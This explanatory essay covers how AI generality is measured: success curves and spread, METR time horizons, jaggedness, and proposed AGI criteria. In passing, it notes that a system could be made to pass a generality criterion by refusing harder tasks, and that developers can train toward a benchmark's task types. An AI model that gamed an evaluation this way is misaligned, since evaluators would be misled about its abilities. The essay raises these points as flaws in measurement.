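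The agent characteristic curve can't show a shift from refusals to confident mistakes, because both score 0. A model could therefore become more capable and more general while its failures became more dangerous to someone who doesn't check its answers. Errors on easy questions do show up, because they make the curve start below 1. The same rate of these errors gives a larger spread as capability grows, because it applies over a longer range of difficulties.

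These results cover models up to GPT-4 and are now out of date. ADeLe is poorly suited to updating them because Zhou and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which GPT-4-level models scored 75% or more. They wanted to avoid having too many trivial questions, but a tester needs such questions to find out whether a model has become reliable on them. The fitted curves of the weakest models did start well below full success, which the researchers attribute to trouble following instructions.

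### Time horizons as success curves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty only by the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. This is close to using only ADeLe's volume scale, so tasks of the same length can differ in all the other demands.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt tasks in those fields. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times, but METR estimates it when there are no reliable times. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success against the logarithm of task length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

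A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a tester can't make a long task by joining short ones together.

The two horizons are enough to work out the agent's spread. Let x be the length of a task in doublings (the binary logarithm of its time) and m the 50% horizon on that scale. The fitted curve is

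ψ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m)))

where k is its steepness. Success is 80% when e^(k(x − m)) is a quarter, which happens ln 4 / k, or 1.386/k, doublings below m. That distance is the gap g between the two horizons. The spread of such a curve is π/(k√3), or 1.814/k, so

S = (1.814 / 1.386) × g = 1.31g

If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, g is log₂ 5 = 2.32 doublings and the spread is about 3.0 doublings.

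The formula needs a scale of doublings because the area under the fitted curve can be infinite when measured in minutes. This happens whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, because the curve then falls too slowly. In doublings, the area is finite once we choose a zero point for the scale. We can use one second, which is far below the horizons of current models.

### Whether the spread has fallen

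The table applies the formula to METR's estimates for six models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. Version 1.0 refers to METR's original measurements and version 1.1 to its later ones on a larger set of tasks, so it is safest to compare spreads within a version.

| Model | Version | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Spread (doublings) |
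|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 | 1.1 | 4 min | 37 seconds | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.1 | 4 min | 29 seconds | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | 5.0 |

Capability has risen greatly, but on these figures the spread has not fallen and, if anything, has grown. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the 50% horizon grew about 220-fold and the 80% horizon only about 100-fold.

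Newer models can have a larger spread without doing worse on short tasks. GPT-4 succeeded on 80% of 37-second tasks, while the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of about 98% at that length. Claude Opus 4.6 is better at every length, but its success rate declines over more doublings of task length.

The evidence that the spread has grown is weak, though. The version 1.1 figures in the table are from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fit from following the data too closely. Such a penalty tends to flatten the curve, which increases the spread. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the 80% horizon stayed at 63 minutes, the spread would be 4.6 for a 50% horizon of 12 hours, 3.1 for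 5.3 hours and 7.8 for 66 hours.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

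That flat stretch covers almost four doublings. It inflates the spread of models whose limits lie inside it, such as GPT-4, but not that of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons both lie beyond it. Correcting the scale would therefore probably make the growth in spread look larger.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curves, but not by much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Even if every task had an independent error of that size, removing the errors would lower GPT-5's spread only from 3.2 to about 3.0. An error shared by all the tasks shifts the whole curve sideways, which changes the horizon but not the spread. For instance, accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

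If an agent had the same risk of failing in every minute of every task, measured in human time, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, however capable it was. All six ratios in the table are higher, which suggests that something besides length affects which tasks a model fails.

### Jaggedness among tasks of the same length

METR reports that, within one band of difficulty (tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours), GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

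If the model's success rate in that band was about a half, the variance of its results was 0.25. Only the third of tasks with mixed results can add variance between attempts at the same task, and they can add at most a third of 0.25. At least two-thirds of the variance therefore came from fixed differences between tasks, though the true share may be slightly lower because six attempts can't distinguish a 95% chance from certainty. Trying again would help a user with about a third of these tasks.

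This share could serve as a measure of jaggedness, the popular term for uneven ability across tasks of similar difficulty. It is 0 for an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task, and 1 for an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks. For GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, it is at least about two-thirds.

Research on jaggedness in 2026 has mostly taken other directions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of competence and error that average accuracy hides, where a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a theory of how jaggedness arises in training. They prove that if training keeps concentrating its updates on a few capabilities, the gains must be uneven by at least a certain amount. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*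 (2026) studies networks trained on an artificial task with two known layers, so that researchers can check whether a network has learned the intermediate quantities the task requires. None of these papers provides a score for a current model on tasks of matched difficulty.

The word "jaggedness" also covers patterns that would score very differently on the generality metric. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several kinds, including unevenness between types of task and a collapse in performance as problems become more complex. If a model was reliable up to the point of collapse, its success curve is a step, which indicates full generality on this metric.

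Differences between fields add to the spread. METR found that horizons in other domains showed similar growth but had very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold range is about ten doublings, and horizons distributed evenly over those doublings would have a standard deviation of 2.9 doublings. If the spread within every field were 3.2 doublings, as it is for GPT-5 in software, the pooled curve would have a spread of 4.3 doublings.

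### Memorised answers and missing hard tasks

A model may have memorised the answer to a question that appeared in its training data, even if it can't work the answer out. Suppose the difficulty scale ends at 20, and a model can solve every question up to difficulty 5 and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the harder ones. Its measured capability is 6.5 instead of 5, and its spread is 4.5 instead of 0. A tester can correct for guessing because the number of options gives the guessing rate, but nobody outside the developer knows how many answers the model has memorised. ADeLe's atypicality scale is a partial substitute for that number, since it separates questions that are likely to have been in the training data from those that aren't.

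Developers can also train for the kinds of task in a test without seeing the test. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the horizon. Most were hacking exercises and machine-learning projects, which OpenAI has openly targeted in training its coding models. Even without such training, 14 tasks are very few. If a model always solves some of them and always fails the others, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. On GPT-5's curve, 13 points corresponds to almost a doubling of task length.

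METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The shortage of hard tasks affects the spread even more than the horizon. When a model rarely fails, there is little evidence about how its success falls beyond the 50% point, so that part of the fitted curve is extrapolated from how success fell before it.

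A test that forbids written reasoning is also nearly saturated. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on it. The model's 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. An earlier forecast based on the same tasks was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The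 models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures count as gaps in generality only if the tasks are no harder than those the models can do. If designing a useful evaluation takes an expert several weeks, a model with a limit of two days would fail at it even if it were perfectly general. The same failure would show a serious lack of generality if the task took an expert only an afternoon.

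## Using generality as a criterion for AGI

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that a more objective definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a measure of generality. But they treat generality as a matter of degree and don't say how much of it an AGI needs. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer from their metric has to set a threshold and make several other choices.

### What a criterion has to fix

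A usable criterion might be that a system is an AGI if, on a given battery and difficulty scale, its capability Ψ is at least 10 and its spread S is at most 1 (equivalently, its generality Γ is at least 1). These thresholds are meaningful only for a specified battery and scale.

The battery is harder to choose for AGI than for mazes or letter series, because "general" is supposed to cover nearly everything. Hernández-Orallo points out that a system can be general within a test and still be highly specialised compared with the tasks outside it. One response is to start from all possible tasks, but then they need weights, and if the weights make every outcome equally likely, all agents are equally capable. Suppose the task is to predict the last bit of a four-bit sequence, and all 16 sequences are equally likely. Any three bits are followed by 0 as often as by 1, so every predictor is right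 half the time. The "no free lunch" theorems extend this result to learning in general.

Another option is to give more weight to tasks with short descriptions, but a few very simple tasks then get most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo prefers that the tester first draw a difficulty level, with every level equally likely, then a random solution of that difficulty, and finally a task which that solution solves. This makes the solutions within a level as varied as possible.

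For language models, even listing the tasks is a problem, because users can combine them freely. Burden gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. If tasks vary in six ways, with ten possible values each, there are a million combinations.

The criterion also has to specify whether the system must already have the skills or only be able to learn them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested only existing skills. They think the metric could also cover learning, with difficulty depending on how much training or help the agent gets. But some skills depend on others. An animal can't learn to find food before it can recognise food, for example, so a single scale of difficulty would have to become a graph of dependencies. They describe this as a research programme for years to come.

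### Reasons to use generality

Many definitions of AGI mix up generality with capability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a range of them, including one that requires a system to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Hernández-Orallo complained in 2018 that people were using "AGI" as a synonym for human-level AI or even superintelligence, without analysing what the "G" meant. If generality and capability are scored separately, a system can be general while still far below human level.

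By this criterion, a system can be general but weak. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks. They also suggested that developers could make general systems safer by limiting their resources, which would also limit their capability. This option is hard to describe if "more general" means "more powerful".

A generality requirement would also reveal when a high average comes from skill in only some areas, however the system was built. A developer could combine hundreds of specialised programs with a switch that picks one for each task. Hernández-Orallo accepts that such a system may be general if the programs cover the easy tasks. If they leave some easy tasks uncovered, the system's spread goes up.

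On a broad enough battery, though, a system would struggle to score high on both measures with ready-made solutions alone. Suppose difficulty is the length of the shortest solution in bits, and a system stores a separate solution for every task up to difficulty Ψ. There are about 2^h solutions of length h, so Hernández-Orallo calculates that the system needs (Ψ − 1) × 2^(Ψ+1) + 2 bits of storage. This is about 18,000 bits for a capability Ψ of 10, 62 billion bits for 30, and 14 million gigabytes for 50. The calculation assumes that the solutions have nothing in common, so a system that did well at high difficulties would have to learn solutions or build them from shared parts, which is much of what people hope for from an AGI.

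Burden argues that calling a system fit for purpose amounts to predicting that it will do well enough on tasks nobody has tested it on. An average score supports that prediction only if the future tasks resemble the test. If a system is known to be highly general, a user can predict its results from a task's difficulty.

### Generality in place of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* argues that evaluators should stop trying to measure the intelligence of language models and measure generality instead. It identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI:

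- **Generality:** a system should do well on a broad range of tasks.
- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
- **Realism:** intelligence is a real property that explains success on the tasks.

The paper keeps only the first. Part of its evidence is that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test intelligence, and on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. This is fairly weak evidence, since people may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with ability.

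The main argument is a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who aims for generality trains a robot on all three sports, and it does well. The engineer who assumes stability trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The realist looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and can't find one that fits.

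However, the example unfairly favors the successful engineer, who knew about all three sports in advance, and those sports are also a fixed set of tasks. If their demands conflict too much for the realist's robot, it isn't clear why the first engineer's robot can meet them all. The argument does show that one can measure breadth without believing in a hidden property called intelligence, and a criterion for AGI could use that.

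The paper is less clear about what to measure. It formally defines generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, but later argues that this is inadequate. An agent whose high average comes from skill in only some areas is general under the definition but not under the later argument. Only the later argument supports using the agent characteristic curve as a criterion.

The definition also brings back some of the stability that the paper rejects, because someone has to choose the distribution of tasks. The diverse and representative sample that the paper proposes, drawn at the time of testing, is more flexible than a permanent list. But two laboratories with different samples could disagree about whether the same system is an AGI.

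A theorem in the paper could also mislead anyone designing the battery. It gives the error of an average over n tasks, with m questions each, as proportional to 1/√(nm), but only the error from noise within tasks shrinks that way. Differences between tasks add error that more questions per task can't reduce. Suppose a model's true success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With ten randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of its estimated overall average is at least 9.5 points, even with a million questions per task. A battery for AGI therefore needs many different tasks more than it needs many questions per task.

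### A chess program in a wider battery

Imagine a program that solves every chess problem up to difficulty 8 and none beyond. On a battery of chess problems, its spread is 0, so it is perfectly general. Now add three equally weighted domains in which it can do nothing. Its success rate falls to 25% at every difficulty up to 8, so

Ψ = 0.25 × 8 = 2

S = √(2 × 0.25 × 32 − 2²) = √12 = 3.46

The same program has gone from perfect generality to very little. This result is correct for the wider battery, and it shows how much measured generality depends on the choice of domains. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, acknowledge that the curve doesn't show whether a system can work in very different areas.

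Spread also behaves strangely as the battery widens further. The last column below gives normalised generality on a scale that runs to 20, using the straight-line formula.

| Share of domains the program can do | Ψ | S | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Half | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| A quarter | 2 | 3.46 | 0.67 |
| One in 100 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A program that can handle only one domain in 100 has a smaller spread S than one that can handle half of them, and would pass a requirement that S be at most 1. γ ranks these programs in the right order, but it never falls below 0.6, however narrow the program is. Requiring a minimum capability as well solves this problem, because the narrowest program has almost no capability.

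Requiring both scores gives a guarantee about breadth. Suppose a domain makes up a share w of the battery at every difficulty, and an agent fails all of it. Its success rate can't exceed 1 − w anywhere. The smallest spread it can have comes from a curve that stays at this ceiling and then drops to 0, so

S ≥ Ψ × √(w / (1 − w))

If a battery has ten equal domains, an agent that completely fails one has a spread of at least a third of its capability. An agent can't meet a criterion of capability at least 10 and spread at most 1 if it completely fails a domain that makes up more than about 1% of the battery. This result only covers domains in the battery, and it assumes that difficulty 8 in chess, for example, means the same as difficulty 8 in translation.

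### Learning more and becoming less general

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a capability of 5 and a spread of 0. Suppose it then learns to solve everything between difficulties 8 and 9, and forgets nothing. Its capability rises to 6 and its moment to 12.5 + 8.5 = 21, so its spread rises to √(2 × 21 − 6²) ≈ 2.45.

The new agent can do everything the old one could, and more, but it no longer counts as an AGI under a criterion that requires a capability of at least 5 and a spread of at most 1. If it later learns to do all tasks of difficulty 5 to 8, its spread returns to 0 and it counts as an AGI again. A developer could also make such a system pass by having it refuse tasks of difficulty 8 to 9.

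Defenders of the metric can reply that capability and generality should be read together. The new agent's capability went up, so a reader who sees both scores won't think it got worse. Its lower generality is also informative, because solving a task of difficulty 8.5 no longer implies that the agent can solve one of difficulty 6. Another agent with the same capability of 6 could have solved every task up to difficulty 6.

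This is a good defence of the metric as a description, but a yes-or-no criterion still needs a threshold. If the criterion includes a maximum spread, some agents will stop counting as AGI because they have learned something new.

A criterion could instead use the difficulty up to which an agent succeeds on everything. In the 2018 notes, Hernández-Orallo calls the agent's curve saturated up to that difficulty. Both versions of the agent are saturated up to 5, and learning something new can never lower this value. The chess program isn't saturated at any level once the battery includes the other domains. The criterion could require saturation up to some difficulty, with a tolerance of perhaps 5% so that one careless mistake doesn't disqualify an agent. However, it would ignore everything the agent can do beyond that difficulty, including dangerous things.

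### Where to put the threshold

If a criterion for AGI required perfect generality, a γ of 1, most or all of the people tested would fail it. Their average γ was 0.31 on mazes and 0.45 on letter series. Even a threshold of 0 would exclude 13% of the people who solved mazes. A criterion for general intelligence that people fail is hard to defend, because people are the usual example of general intelligence.

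Lowering the threshold to a fixed value such as 0.5 doesn't help. The average person would still fail on mazes, while the average program that classifies iris flowers would pass easily. γ depends so much on the battery that a threshold from one battery can't be used for another.

The threshold could instead be set by testing people on the same battery as the AI system. For example, a system might have to be at least as general as an adult at the tenth percentile of generality. This makes humans the standard again, but only for generality, since the required capability could still be far below or above theirs.

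A threshold could also come from what users need. If success never rises with difficulty, it is at least 90% on tasks three or more spreads below the agent's capability. A user who needs that success rate on everything up to difficulty 10 could require capability minus three spreads, Ψ − 3S, to be at least 10. An agent with a capability of 13 and a spread of 1 would pass, as would one with a capability of 16 and a spread of 2. Unlike a fixed maximum spread, this requirement lets greater capability make up for a larger spread. On METR's tasks, a maximum spread of three doublings would have admitted GPT-3.5 and excluded Claude Opus 4.6, which is far better at every length of task.

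### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies systems by performance and generality. The performance levels compare a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. An "emerging" system performs roughly as well as an unskilled person, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system is narrow if it handles a clearly scoped set of tasks and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks.

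The grid can be expressed as a success curve, where difficulty is the human percentile to beat and the curve's height is the share of tasks on which the system beats it. The grid uses the curve's height at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. Capability is the system's average percentile, and spread is the standard deviation of its percentiles.

A system's level on the grid reflects little of its performance on the tasks that fall outside "most". For example, an invented system at the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and at the 5th on the other four is a virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half. Its capability is 61 and its spread is 46. Another invented system, at the 49th percentile on all ten tasks, has a capability of 49 and a spread of 0, but it doesn't reach the competent level. The grid does have the advantage that a system can't drop a level by learning something.

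*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five degrees of generality instead of a choice between narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the degrees as covering a single task, a group of related tasks, several domains, most human cognitive domains, and all human cognitive domains. The chess program gets the lowest degree whatever other tasks are in the battery, so this rating is more stable than the spread. But the scale depends on how its users divide tasks into domains, the same problem that made variance across tasks unreliable in the 24-question example.

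*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises the 2023 grid for making generality explicit. It objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. A criterion based on success curves would also need such a procedure, and the procedure would have to cover more choices. A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to fill in some of the detail with a taxonomy of cognitive abilities. It concludes that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and don't compare AI with people robustly enough.

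### A profile of ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a leading theory of human abilities and gives each a weight of 10%. A system earns points by passing tests. For the commonsense part of general knowledge, for example, it must exceed 85% on one benchmark and 80% on another. A total of 100% counts as AGI.

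| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now out of date, but the table shows how the method works. It displays breadth directly, which clearly distinguishes a chess program from an AGI.

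Critics object to adding up the points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't store new memories should get nine points for being fast. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), strength in one domain can also hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give GPT-5 a score of 0.

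These objections apply to using a score below 100%, such as 57%, to measure how close a system is to AGI. They don't apply to the criterion itself, which requires full marks in every domain, so strength in one domain can't make up for the lack of another.

The profile doesn't contain enough information to calculate the spread. The standard deviation of the domain scores rose from 27 percentage points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5, but this again measures variation across tasks of unknown difficulty. A zero in long-term memory storage also doesn't prove that GPT-5 fails every such task, because a system that narrowly misses a pass mark gets no credit. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that many of the tests are simple for people, so failing them would lower generality considerably on a difficulty scale based on human performance.

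Requiring a pass in every domain could also exclude most well-educated adults. Suppose 80% of them pass each of the ten domains. The share who pass all ten would be 11% if passing one domain were independent of passing the others, and 80% if the same people passed every domain.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) also requires a system to pass in every area, but scores each area by the system's worst result on any test battery, with fixed resources. Its "AGI" level further requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement, so a system could meet every breadth requirement and still not qualify.

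The criteria give different verdicts on the two problem cases and on careless errors:

| Criterion | Chess program | Agent that adds a pocket of hard skills | Errors on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Ψ and maximum S | Fails if the battery includes other domains | Can lose its status | Count heavily |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow | Keeps its level | Matter if they lower its human percentile |
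| Hendrycks and colleagues | Scores close to 0% | Keeps its points | Matter if they take it below a pass mark |

Plotting success against task difficulty within each domain would combine the advantages of these approaches. The profile would show which domains are missing, and the curves would show whether the system is reliable on easy tasks in the others.

### Uses in safety, policy and forecasting

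Few people have used the metric outside evaluation research. The main safety paper, *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* by Burden and Hernández-Orallo, proposes treating generality, capability and control as separate, measurable factors in the risk an AI system poses. Control here means that the agent acts deliberately and reliably.

Generality could raise or lower risk. A system that can do many kinds of things takes longer to check, but its failures are easier to anticipate. For example, it is reassuring to know that an automated assistant will handle all the easy tasks. Capability can also affect risk either way. An incompetent system can be dangerous because it fails at its job, and a very capable one because people can't foresee how it will solve a problem.

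Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate the factors with a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square within a fixed number of steps. Some squares are pits, and an agent that falls into one stays there. They define the terms as follows:

- **Difficulty** is the chance that an agent moving at random fails to reach the goal.
- **Capability** is the area under the agent's success curve, and **generality** is roughly the curve's steepness.
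- **Control** is high if the agent visits a predictable set of squares. The average includes only grids on which it succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number.
- **Risk** is the chance of falling into a pit.

An agent that reaches only nearby goals is general but not very capable, while one that reaches only goals in the upper half of the grid is specialised.

The paper's definition of difficulty implies that the random agent's capability is not low, contrary to the paper's expectation. On a grid of difficulty h, the random agent succeeds with probability 1 − h, so its curve is a straight line from 1 to 0. If difficulties cover the whole range, its capability is half the maximum and its γ is two-thirds. The same effect raised the generality of the Atari programs.

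The paper also claims that more control means less risk, because an agent with predictable movements is less likely to stray from a successful path into a pit. But control is measured only on grids where the chance of falling into a pit is already at most δ, since an agent that falls into a pit can't reach the goal. Nearly all the risk comes from the other grids. An agent could have perfect control by this definition and still walk into a pit whenever a grid is too hard for it. The paper proposes the grid but reports no experiments on it, so the relationship between generality and risk remains untested there.

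Tying safety rules to generality could also exempt an agent as it becomes more dangerous. Suppose the agent that can do everything up to difficulty 5 learns hacking skills of difficulty 8 to 9, but nothing else above 5. It is now more dangerous but less general by this metric, so a rule that applied only to highly general systems would stop covering it. Regulators would need to test for dangerous skills separately.

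Other work on risk uses the word "generality" without the metric. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, proposes risk tiers for AI systems based on their autonomy, generality and intelligence. It uses the word to mean breadth of capability, application and learning, and doesn't calculate generality from success curves. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* describes a project at the University of Cambridge, led by Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, to map the risks of AGI from the perspective of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is, but they don't use the metric for their five degrees of generality.

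As of December 2026, no law or well-known forecasting question seems to use Γ or γ. A question such as "Will an AI system reach a γ of 0.9 before 2030?" would need to fix the battery and the end of the scale in advance. Adding impossible items to a battery raises γ, so the question could otherwise resolve as "yes" without any progress in AI.
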